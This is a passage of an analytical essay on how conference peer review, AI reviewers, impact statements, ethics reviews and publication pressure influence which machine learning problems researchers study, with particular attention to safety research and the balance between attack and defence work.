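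Others would rather repair the system. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) argues for redesigning the review process and uses a simulation to compare this with limiting submissions. Cortes and Lawrence made the simpler suggestion that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and the program committee decide how to combine the scores. This would help anyone who wants to steer research, because a conference could openly give some weight to safety instead of hoping that thousands of reviewers would each do so.

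Recht questions whether acceptance is a fair measure of a paper. A noisy reward can be unfair to individuals and still move a field, as long as authors believe in it. Some evidence suggests that authors' beliefs don't track their odds closely. In 2021 the median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%. If NeurIPS announced that it wanted more safety research, authors this optimistic might well work on it, even if the announcement changed their real chances by only a few points. But authors who already expect acceptance have little reason to switch topics to improve their chances.

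Researchers may also stop believing in peer review if they constantly hear it called a lottery. One young researcher who had studied in India commented under Recht's post that people there still regard NeurIPS and ICML papers as high honours. The researcher felt "broken" by Recht's argument and asked how anyone could feel that their work mattered if acceptance was luck.

Reviewers seem to agree enough to shift a field gradually, though a small safety bonus might have no effect. In the earlier example of ten researchers choosing between two problems, nobody moved to the neglected one until its credit passed a threshold. Noise makes that threshold harder to reach, since it roughly halved the bonus's value to an average paper.

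### What AI reviewers with the same biases would do

AI reviewers might reduce the noise. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October experiment in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for about a third.

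Voss considers these results a failure, although scores for at least 91.5% of papers met the looser standard of staying within one point across all ten runs. Some models are much less consistent. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These results are not directly comparable with the NeurIPS trials, because rerunning a model is different from asking another person.

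AI reviews can be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they asked former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs, and the editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thought the paper overclaimed but accepted that the AI reviews did better on basically every measure in it.

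But a more consistent reviewer also applies its biases more consistently. Suppose, in the earlier example, that every reviewer takes 0.5 off papers on an unfamiliar subject. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the subject's acceptance rate falls from 25% to 15%. If AI removed the noise entirely, the rate would fall to 12%. Resubmitting wouldn't help if the next conference used the same model, because the paper would get the same score, whereas three new human reviewers might have different biases.

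A December study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues suggests that using several companies' models would not solve this, because the models share many blind spots. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that the researchers had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Together, the eight models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had mentioned. The panel matched independent human ratings only about as well as 2.4 to 3 people would. When the researchers showed each model the others' reviews, the models' scores moved closer together but no closer to people's.

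Wei and colleagues also asked nine AI models to decide whether to accept each paper. When given AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when given the human reviews. The conference's decisions may have been wrong in some of these cases, and the models may have noticed problems that people missed. Still, this is good evidence that a unanimous panel of AI reviewers is much less reassuring than it appears.

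Averaging reviews doesn't remove a bias they share. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer with "reject blindness", meaning it rarely gave failing scores to papers that deserved them. Averaging its scores over several runs made them less random but no less generous.

Some AI judgements already reach the people who decide which papers to accept. Voss cites an estimate that AI generated 21% of the 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that area chairs at AAAI could see the AI reviews the conference had attached to its papers. It also cites evidence that AI reviewers give higher ratings to papers written by AI.

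It is unclear whether these biases would help or hurt safety research. Work that follows a familiar pattern, such as making models robust to attacks, would probably do well, but work on an unfamiliar question might do badly because the AI reviews at AAAI were weak at judging novelty and significance. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could push science toward conventional ideas. Musgrave describes a fear that the prompts given to AI reviewers would lock in whichever views were dominant when journals adopted them.

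A conference could also use AI to steer research deliberately by including relevance to safety in the prompt. In the example without noise, a bonus of 0.5 would raise the acceptance rate for safety papers from 25% to 43%, more than human reviewers could achieve with the same bonus. Jessica argues that any automated check becomes a way to steer research, because authors adapt to it, and that its designers should state their assumptions so that researchers can debate them.

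Whoever wrote such a prompt and the company that trained the model would each have more influence over the field's priorities than any area chair has now. King asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". The question is especially awkward for safety research, because many of its papers are about the failings of those companies' models.

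## What impact statements and ethics reviews have changed

Conferences have asked authors to think about harm since 2020, long enough for researchers to check some of the predictions behind the rules. The rules might lead authors to write better statements about harm. They might also lead authors to improve the papers themselves, for example by dropping a dubious dataset or adding a safeguard. Or they might lead authors to choose different research next time, which matters most to anyone who wants to steer the field.

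Most of the evidence is about published statements, whose effects are much easier to see because anyone can read a statement and judge whether it is thoughtful. Seeing whether a paper improved requires comparing versions, or at least reading what the authors and reviewers said to each other. Finding out whether a rule changed researchers' choices would require knowing what they would have studied without it.

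### What authors wrote when they had to

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable".

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on the model's ethical issues. Opting out was most common in theory papers, at 25%, and least common in papers on the social aspects of machine learning, at 1%. The other three-quarters of theory papers had some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had made statements optional for very theoretical work.

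The statements tended to emphasize benefits over harms. On average they contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", and twice as many words for strengths as for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit or a harm without using any of these words.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, 2021) read 300 randomly chosen impact statements, stopping when further ones added little. Efficiency was the most common type of impact, at 30%, but authors often didn't explain how a more efficient method would affect society. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Some authors praised their work at length and added a caveat at the end, such as a remark that any reinforcement learning method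 might have military uses.

None of the impact types on their list is about AI systems escaping human control. The word "safety" appears 202 times in the full set of statements, about half as often as "privacy", but it can also refer to things like a self-driving car's brakes. The 2020 rule seems to have produced much more writing about the concerns of ethics research than about loss of control.

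For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement. More than 75% thought reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about their work's broader impact.

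The survey was small and open to anyone who saw it online, so the percentages are rough. Still, the belief that reviewers ignored the statements is a problem for the theory behind them. In Hecht and colleagues' hypothetical example, a crowdwork researcher reads about low pay because she expects reviewers to ask about it, but most of the surveyed authors seem not to have expected such questions.

The timing of the 2020 statements also gave them little chance of changing the research they described. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had probably written the statements near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced.

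### When the statement became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the required impact statement with a checklist and encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts somewhere in the paper. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) found a discussion in 768 of that year's papers, or 32.9%, by searching for phrases such as "societal impact". About 90% of papers had made some attempt at one the year before.

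To check whether the search had missed any discussions, the researchers read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found none. The sample was so small that the search could have missed discussions in about a fifth of the 1,566 papers without the check revealing it. Even then, fewer than half of all papers would have had one.

This is good evidence that many authors had written about impact only because they had to. It is an imperfect test of the requirement's effect, because NeurIPS also started asking only about negative impacts and counting the discussion toward the page limit at the same time, although it gave authors an extra page.

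Liu and colleagues analysed a random sample of 231 of the statements and found little sign that authors took more care when they wrote one voluntarily. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and 2%, or five papers, had done something about it. One of the five had developed an approximation that reduced the computing power, and so the energy, needed to train a model. Authors more often left the problem to practitioners, to their subfield or to future work. Some blamed hypothetical malicious users, whom they could not control.

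### The NeurIPS ethics reviews of 2021

An ethics reviewer can ask for changes to the paper itself. In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, and ordinary reviewers could send them a paper by ticking a box. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%.

The ethics reviewers often wanted authors only to discuss a problem, but in other cases they asked for new experiments, a different dataset or restrictions on sharing code. The chairs made acceptance conditional on changes for eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which joined the process late, had ten flagged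 papers and one rejection partly for ethical reasons.

The eight conditional acceptances are the best evidence that ethics review improved papers, because NeurIPS checked that the authors had made the changes. For other papers, the evidence is mainly authors' promises to make changes. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn.

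Two-thirds of these reviews asked authors to add material and only 6% asked them to remove any, so the usual improvement was a longer discussion. The public reviews probably make authors look more responsive than they were, because NeurIPS did not publish the reviews of 215 rejected papers. Authors replied to only 31% of all ethics reviews that year.

Flagging was the least reliable part of the process. On 97% of the flagged papers, only one reviewer had raised a flag. In that year's consistency experiment, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with three in common. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But each committee failed to flag about six in seven of the papers the other flagged.

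Some of those papers did not need an ethics review. Among the 202 flagged papers that received two ethics reviews, neither ethics reviewer found an ethical issue in about 35%, and the two disagreed about another 26%. Bengio and colleagues described some of the papers that were flagged by mistake. Some reviewers had flagged a paper because they disliked how it presented its results. Others had reported plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review.

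False negatives, the papers that reviewers should have flagged but didn't, are harder to count. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found papers that reviewers had missed. This supports Williams and Gilbert's doubt about whether ordinary researchers would recognise harms. Bengio and colleagues recommended better training and a systematic search in future years. Such a search works well for datasets with known names but would be much less useful for dangers that nobody has described yet.

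NeurIPS accepted 16% of papers flagged for ethics review, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flagged papers may just have been weaker, since reviewers flagged some papers because they disliked them. But authors who saw the lower rate as a penalty for ethical problems might avoid risky subjects.

The organisers called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and said they wanted to prompt reflection. They therefore sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers even when acceptance was unlikely, which the chairs had not done in 2020. Because the aim was educational, a single rejection in 2021 doesn't mean the process failed. The best test would be what authors did in their next project, but the organisers did not report tracking this.

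In about 15% of the public reviews, the ethics reviewer noted that a problem was common to a whole subfield. One wrote that people could misuse a paper's image-generating method, but that this was hardly unique to the paper and should not prevent its acceptance. This is fair to authors, who shouldn't have to answer for everyone working on the same subject, but it means that every paper in a subfield can pass ethics review without anyone deciding whether the subfield is a good direction for research.

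### Review before the money arrives

Funders see projects much earlier than conferences do, but Prunkl and colleagues noted that application forms tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Stanford University tried to use the funding stage to make researchers think about harm.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers applying for certain AI grants at the university had to describe the risks their project posed to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they would design the project to reduce those risks. The funding programme first chose proposals for their scientific merit. At least two members of a panel of academics, from departments as different as medicine and philosophy, then read each chosen proposal and sent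 comments. If the reviewers had concerns, the researchers had to respond. The programme released no money until the process was complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in that year. It asked for responses from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, then supported every proposal. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether these would replace teachers, and whether a tutor designed to keep pupils enrolled would focus on those least likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present and to consulting experts on educational equity.

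In a survey about the smaller grants, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so it is unclear whether the true share was a majority.

In the interviews, four of the 16 researchers could name something they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer, whose project concerned well-being in buildings, said that the team "might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". This is the closest these studies come to showing that a review changed what someone studied, but it is one person's account of a plan, and the team was still working on buildings. Six others expected the review to influence their projects later. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that worried the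 panel.

Another engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. Hecht and colleagues had hoped that conference reviewers would have this effect. The Stanford panel was more likely to have it, because researchers knew that it would read their statements closely and could delay their funding.

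Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their results. The researchers who went through the review were reporting on themselves, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and a third of those who received the survey didn't answer. The study also had no comparison group of similar projects that went without a review. The panel saw only proposals that the programme already wanted to fund, so it could mainly change how researchers did their work and seldom what they studied.

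The scheme has since grown. In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute whose grants the scheme covers, counted more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds. These figures show that a university can keep such a review going for years, but they don't show how many projects changed.

### How authors answer the checklist now

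The NeurIPS checklist has lasted much longer than the required statement. *FormCoach* (2025) reproduces the instructions, which say that a paper without the checklist will be rejected unread. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "NA" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society.

There seems to be no recent count of the answers. A few examples show why a simple count might mislead:

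- *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), a theoretical paper on a type of model often used to generate images, has the answer "yes". The justification is that the paper includes an impact statement and that the authors have no concerns, since the work is mostly theoretical.
- *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) has "N/A", with an explanation that the paper covers benefits but not harms.
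- *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), on statistical methods, has "no" for almost the same reason. Its authors mention that their work could reduce p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until a result looks significant, but they don't discuss harms.
- *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) has a fuller answer. Its authors worry that readers could take their result as a reason to give up on measuring uncertainty about the effects of treatments, so they explain carefully where it applies.

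The first three checklists identify no harm, yet each has a different answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reprints the guidelines, which say that "NA" should mean the work has no impact on society. That doesn't fit a paper that describes its benefits. A count of the "yes" answers would include a paper with no concerns and exclude one whose authors admit that they ignored the question. Four papers are too few to show how common this is, and all four are fairly technical, so their authors may have had little to report.

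Some authors can still meet a requirement for an impact statement by copying one. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper about AI agents that create their own tools, still contains the instructions from a conference template. They require an impact statement, but authors whose work has familiar implications may use a ready-made one word for word. It says that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The template warns authors that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

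Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact...*, interviewed 25 researchers who worked in industry or had spent long periods there. Sixteen said they started thinking about the impact statement only near the deadline. All but two confused harm to society with other matters, such as protecting study participants. One said industry researchers treat conference requirements as mere checklists, and another felt that such requirements took away some of an author's freedom.

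Several researchers took possible harms more seriously when a product team was going to use their work. One group had been "just doing [their] own thing" with theory, and began to ask what could go wrong when its systems went into products. But employers' priorities could also discourage researchers from speaking up. A junior researcher who worried about under-18s misusing a face-swapping algorithm said nothing because they didn't want to spoil a manager's excitement.

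Deng and colleagues chose their interviewees for their experience rather than at random, so 16 out of 25 is not an estimate for the industry. The interviews also date from 2023. Still, like the 2020 survey, they suggest that a conference form comes too late and matters too little to affect most projects.

### The comparison nobody has made

*Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing a research question as a separate ethical matter from considering a project's consequences or reducing its harms. A researcher can do the last two well without ever asking whether to work on something else.

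The 2020 NeurIPS rule requiring impact statements was a poor test of whether such a requirement affects what researchers choose to study. Most authors learned of the rule after they had chosen their projects, and NeurIPS withdrew it the following year, so hardly anyone can have chosen a subject expecting to write a full statement about it. The lack of evidence that the rule changed research agendas is therefore weak evidence that a lasting requirement would not change them.

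Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested checking whether problems raised in one year's impact statements became research topics in later years, and interviewing authors about how they chose their next questions. Both would be useful, but neither would establish whether the statements changed what researchers study. Research on bias or privacy could grow because of new laws, scandals or grants, and people are not always good at explaining why they changed direction.

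A better study would compare researchers who faced a requirement with similar researchers who did not, and follow both groups for several years. After 2020, someone could have compared regular NeurIPS authors with researchers who published at conferences without a requirement. That would be difficult now because many conferences have adopted one and researchers often submit to several conferences. A funder could run a more reliable trial by randomly choosing which applicants must go through a review like Stanford's and telling them before they write their proposals. It would then record what both groups propose and later publish.

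A trial of whether ethics review leads researchers to choose less harmful subjects would need to be large. Suppose that 5% of researchers would move to a less harmful subject without the review and 10% would with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 435 researchers in each group, or 870 in total, which is more than three times as many as the Stanford scheme had worked with by 2024. A large national funder or a conference the size of NeurIPS could recruit enough people, but no such trial seems to have been published. Nobody has yet shown that writing about harm, or discussing it with an ethics reviewer, changes what researchers choose to study.

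## How publication pressure shapes the choice of problems

Authors write an impact statement in a couple of hours near the deadline, but they are under pressure to publish from the first day of a project. That pressure may influence what they study far more than any ethics rule does, even though nobody designed it to.

A doctoral student with one year for research could spend it trying to beat the best score on a benchmark, with each paper taking four months and having a 30% chance of acceptance. Or the student could spend the whole year testing whether a popular safety method fails under conditions its inventors never tried, and write one paper with a 40% chance of acceptance. These numbers are invented, but the problem is common. The student can expect 0.9 acceptances from three benchmark papers and 0.4 from the slower study. Even if reviewers came to favor safety research enough to double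 the study's chances, its expected acceptances would rise only to 0.8.

The two main theories of how rewards like this change a field differ on whether people have to respond to the reward for the change to happen.

### Effort goes to what gets measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

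The same reasoning applies to the student:

1. The student has limited attention, so an hour spent on one project is an hour taken from the other.
2. Hiring committees can count accepted papers. They can't easily tell how much a question mattered or how carefully the student checked the answer.
3. Committees reward what they can count, so an hour on the benchmark pays better than an hour on the safety study.
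4. The student moves hours to the benchmark until one more hour there is worth no more than an hour on the study. If that point never comes, the study gets nothing.

A student who cares about safety gets some satisfaction from the study, which is part of the reason to do it. But the more a career depends on the number of papers, the more the student has to care about safety to choose the study.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder a neglected task is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. In some cases the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even when a good measurement is available. The employer can also split the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and someone else does the rest. A university can do little of this for students who will soon compete for jobs elsewhere, but a safety institute could pay some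 of its staff a salary to run slow studies.

The argument is mathematical and doesn't measure how strongly researchers respond. It does suggest that the pressure continues after the student has chosen the slow study. Reviewers can see that the student found a failure but can't easily see how many settings the student tried first, which tempts the student to stop at the first striking result.

### Habits can spread without anyone choosing them

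Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that publication pressure would change science even if researchers ignored incentives and worked as they were taught. The process they describe is like natural selection. Researchers' methods vary, and those who use methods that produce more papers get more jobs. Students learn their methods from supervisors and successful colleagues, so the methods that produce more papers spread, even if everyone is honest and doing their best.

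Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories to check that the argument works. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. It detects true hypotheses 80% of the time. A laboratory that puts in more effort, *e*, on a scale from 1 to 100, makes fewer false discoveries but works more slowly. Its chance of starting a study at each step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, and its false-positive rate is 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2*e*). Those formulas give the following results for a laboratory that does only new research:

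| Effort | False-positive rate | Positive results per 100 steps | Share of them that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% |

In the simulation, the least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. At each step, an old laboratory closes, and another with a strong publication record founds a new laboratory that inherits its habits, with occasional small changes. All the laboratories began at an effort of 75, and average effort then fell toward the bottom of the scale.

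Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies in their simulation replications and fined a laboratory 100 times the value of a finding if the finding failed to replicate. The simulated laboratories' effort fell more slowly but still dropped to the minimum, because some careless laboratories always escaped detection, and those were the ones that multiplied.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) replicated the simulation in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. Kohrt rebuilt it from the written description and found a coding error in the original. In one set of runs, laboratories were supposed to evolve their own rate of replication, but the original program ignored that rate when the laboratories chose what to study. With the error fixed, replications grew to make up nearly all research for a while before declining again, and effort still collapsed. Smaldino and McElreath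 (2023) published a correction, and their conclusion stands.

The mechanism can work in a computer simulation, but it is harder to say whether it has worked in real laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although a well-known paper had described the problem in 1962. These results are consistent with the theory, but also with the simpler explanation that large studies are expensive and many researchers misunderstand statistics.

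The simulated laboratories also choose only how carefully to work, not what to study. But the same logic applies if students inherit their supervisors' interests. Suppose half the supervisors in a field do quick benchmark work and half do slow studies, publishing at the rates in the student's example, and that jobs go to their students in proportion to papers. The share doing slow studies falls from 50% to 31% after one academic generation, 16% after two and 8% after three. This happens even if nobody abandons a slow study, because fewer students of the supervisors who do them get jobs.

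Selection matters because reviewing is noisy. A researcher would need hundreds of papers to notice that safety work had a modest advantage in review, but selection can act on differences that nobody notices. Selection is slow, though, and in a field as young as AI safety, people responding to rewards have probably had more effect so far.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

The student also has to guess how reviewers will react to an unfamiliar question. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) ran part of an American medical school's grant competition for research on diseases of the hormone system. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

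Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The gap between the closest and most distant pairings of evaluator and proposal was roughly one point. Because proposals were assigned at random, this is evidence that the closeness caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults.

These experts underrated work in their own field, which complicates Weinberg's complaint that experts overrate their own fields. However, they were judging individual proposals, not dividing money between medicine and physics. At conferences, safety papers could get lower scores than other papers of the same quality if specialists review the safety papers and reviewers with only general knowledge of the subject review the others.

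The result on novelty is weaker evidence. Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject headings, assigned by a librarian, had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points below the least novel. Nearly all of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

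More novel proposals got lower scores in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, but this doesn't prove that reviewers are biased against novelty. Novelty can't be assigned to proposals at random, so the researchers compared proposals that were similar in other ways, such as length and the author's publication record. They had this information for only 689 pairings, and they couldn't rule out that very novel ideas really are less promising.

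Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025) complain in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* that the pursuit of prestigious publications makes scientists prioritize novelty and hide null results. Yet reviewers in the medical competition marked down the most novel ideas. Both can be true if the safest choice is a small variation on a familiar question. For the student, that would mean a slightly different benchmark method, or a known attack tried on a new model.

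### What machine learning authors say they value

Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied the qualities promoted in influential machine learning papers. They chose 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a social need, and 1% discussed possible harm. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that two people labelled 40% of the papers, with an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

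The study describes past practice, since all of the papers came out before NeurIPS required impact statements. It also doesn't show whether reviewers caused the pattern. It had no rejected papers for comparison, and papers become highly cited because later researchers use them, which may have little to do with the reviewers' opinions.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and much larger count. It used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values, ranging from performance and novelty to fairness and effects on society. Computer vision researchers stressed performance, novelty and how widely a method applies. Researchers studying the ethics of computing or how humans use computers were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty.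 Across AI, authors mentioned seven of the ten values more often by the end of the period.

Authors use abstracts to promote their papers, so the wording can change much faster than the research. Smaldino and McElreath mention that the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as common in medical abstracts between 1974 and 2014. Medical research probably did not become 25 times as original over that period. Jiang and colleagues describe what authors emphasise in different fields, but they haven't yet tested whether this emphasis is linked to citations or funding, or whether reviewers caused it.

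Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes the pressure more directly in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, an ICML position paper. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that authors who pursue a single benchmark score tend to leave out negative results and results that would explain why a method works. Reviewers make this worse by treating size and complexity as signs of depth, which the paper calls a "complexity premium", so a small, clean experiment looks slight beside a huge system that sets a new record. This is a well-informed opinion, without a count of how often these things happen, but it describes the student's problem well. The slow study introduces no system and breaks no record, and its main result might be that an existing method is worse than people thought.

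### Attack and defence

Publication pressure could also affect which kinds of safety work people do. Some researchers study how to attack AI systems, for example by tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards or extracting private data from it. Others study how to stop such attacks. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attack research too much.

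Zhang began with 16 systematisation papers, which organise what is known about a fairly mature area of security. Their reference lists contained 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. Zhang then added 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. The average for those 15 was 2.15.

Both figures depend a good deal on how they are calculated. Before duplicates were removed, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see accounts for 172 of those attack papers and only five of the defence papers. Without it, the ratio is 1.10. Leaving out a review of mathematically guaranteed defences instead raises the ratio to 1.92. The survey average is also inflated, because an attack-heavy survey can contribute a ratio of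 five while a defence-heavy one can't go below zero. Dividing the total number of attack papers by the total number of defence papers in the same 15 surveys gives 1.68. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in every version, but the size of the lead is very uncertain.

The balance also varies with where the papers appeared:

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
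| Security conferences and journals | 2.10 |
| AI conferences and journals | 1.12 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |

The three main machine learning conferences therefore lean slightly toward defence. If publication pressure favours attacks, it seems to do so mostly in computer security and computer vision.

Zhang's explanation of the imbalance is more convincing than the count. Researchers who present an attack have to show that it works once, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions. For a defence, they have to persuade reviewers that it will hold against many attacks, including ones designed to get around it, without making the model perform much worse. Each new model also gives attackers a new target and an easy way to write another paper. Building a defence that works in a real product often takes engineering that universities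 can't do, and companies that do it may not publish.

Zhang considers two good replies. The first is that researchers may need to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, in which case it is healthy for attack research to be ahead of defence research. Zhang answers that the gap widened from 2017 to 2022, while the field was maturing, and that one more attack teaches little in well-studied areas. The second is that plenty of defences exist and the problem is getting people to use them. Zhang partly accepts this, and wants more support for deployment as well as for published defences.

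Zhang also admits that reference lists show which papers reviewers of a field chose to cite, not everything researchers wrote. The collection may miss much of the work on safety, alignment and governance. The word "attack" also needs some care, because Zhang applies it to tools that help people evade facial recognition, and the people using those tools would call them protection.

None of this shows that incentives caused the imbalance. To show that, someone would have to compare how often conferences accept attack and defence papers of similar quality, or change the reward and see what researchers do. But if Zhang is right about the standards, the student would find it easier to publish one dramatic failure of the safety method, as an attack paper, than a careful estimate of how often the method fails. A finding that the method holds up would be the hardest of the three to publish.

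### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

Authors adjust to reviewers' habits, reviewers adjust to what authors send, and AI makes both adjustments easier. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a mathematical model of this process. In the model, authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on signs of quality that are quick to check, such as polish, a familiar format or an AI score. Over time, people copy whichever choice is better rewarded.

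In the main example, an acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Exploratory work costs 0.2 and work designed for acceptance costs 0.1. Subtracting the cost from the chance of acceptance gives an author's expected payoff:

| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers using cheap signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Work designed for acceptance | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |

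Authors do better with exploratory work when reviewers are careful, but once more than a quarter of reviews rely on superficial signs of quality, they do better with work designed for acceptance. Such work also adds to reviewers' load, and when more than half of authors do it, reviewers save so much time by relying on superficial signs that they stop checking carefully. The field ends up in one of two stable states. In the bad one, an author who switches to exploratory work gets rejected, and a reviewer who switches to careful checking does extra work for too little benefit, so neither has a reason to change first.

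These results come from equations and simulations with illustrative numbers, not from data on how real authors or reviewers behave. In the example, the bad state produces as many accepted papers as the good one but 40% less scientific value, because Liu and colleagues assumed that an accepted paper designed for acceptance is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one. When they assumed it was worth 120% as much, the ranking of the two states reversed.

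The 25% threshold is equally artificial. Comparing it with the estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 does not show that the field is near a tipping point, because whether a human or an AI wrote a review does not establish how careful it is.

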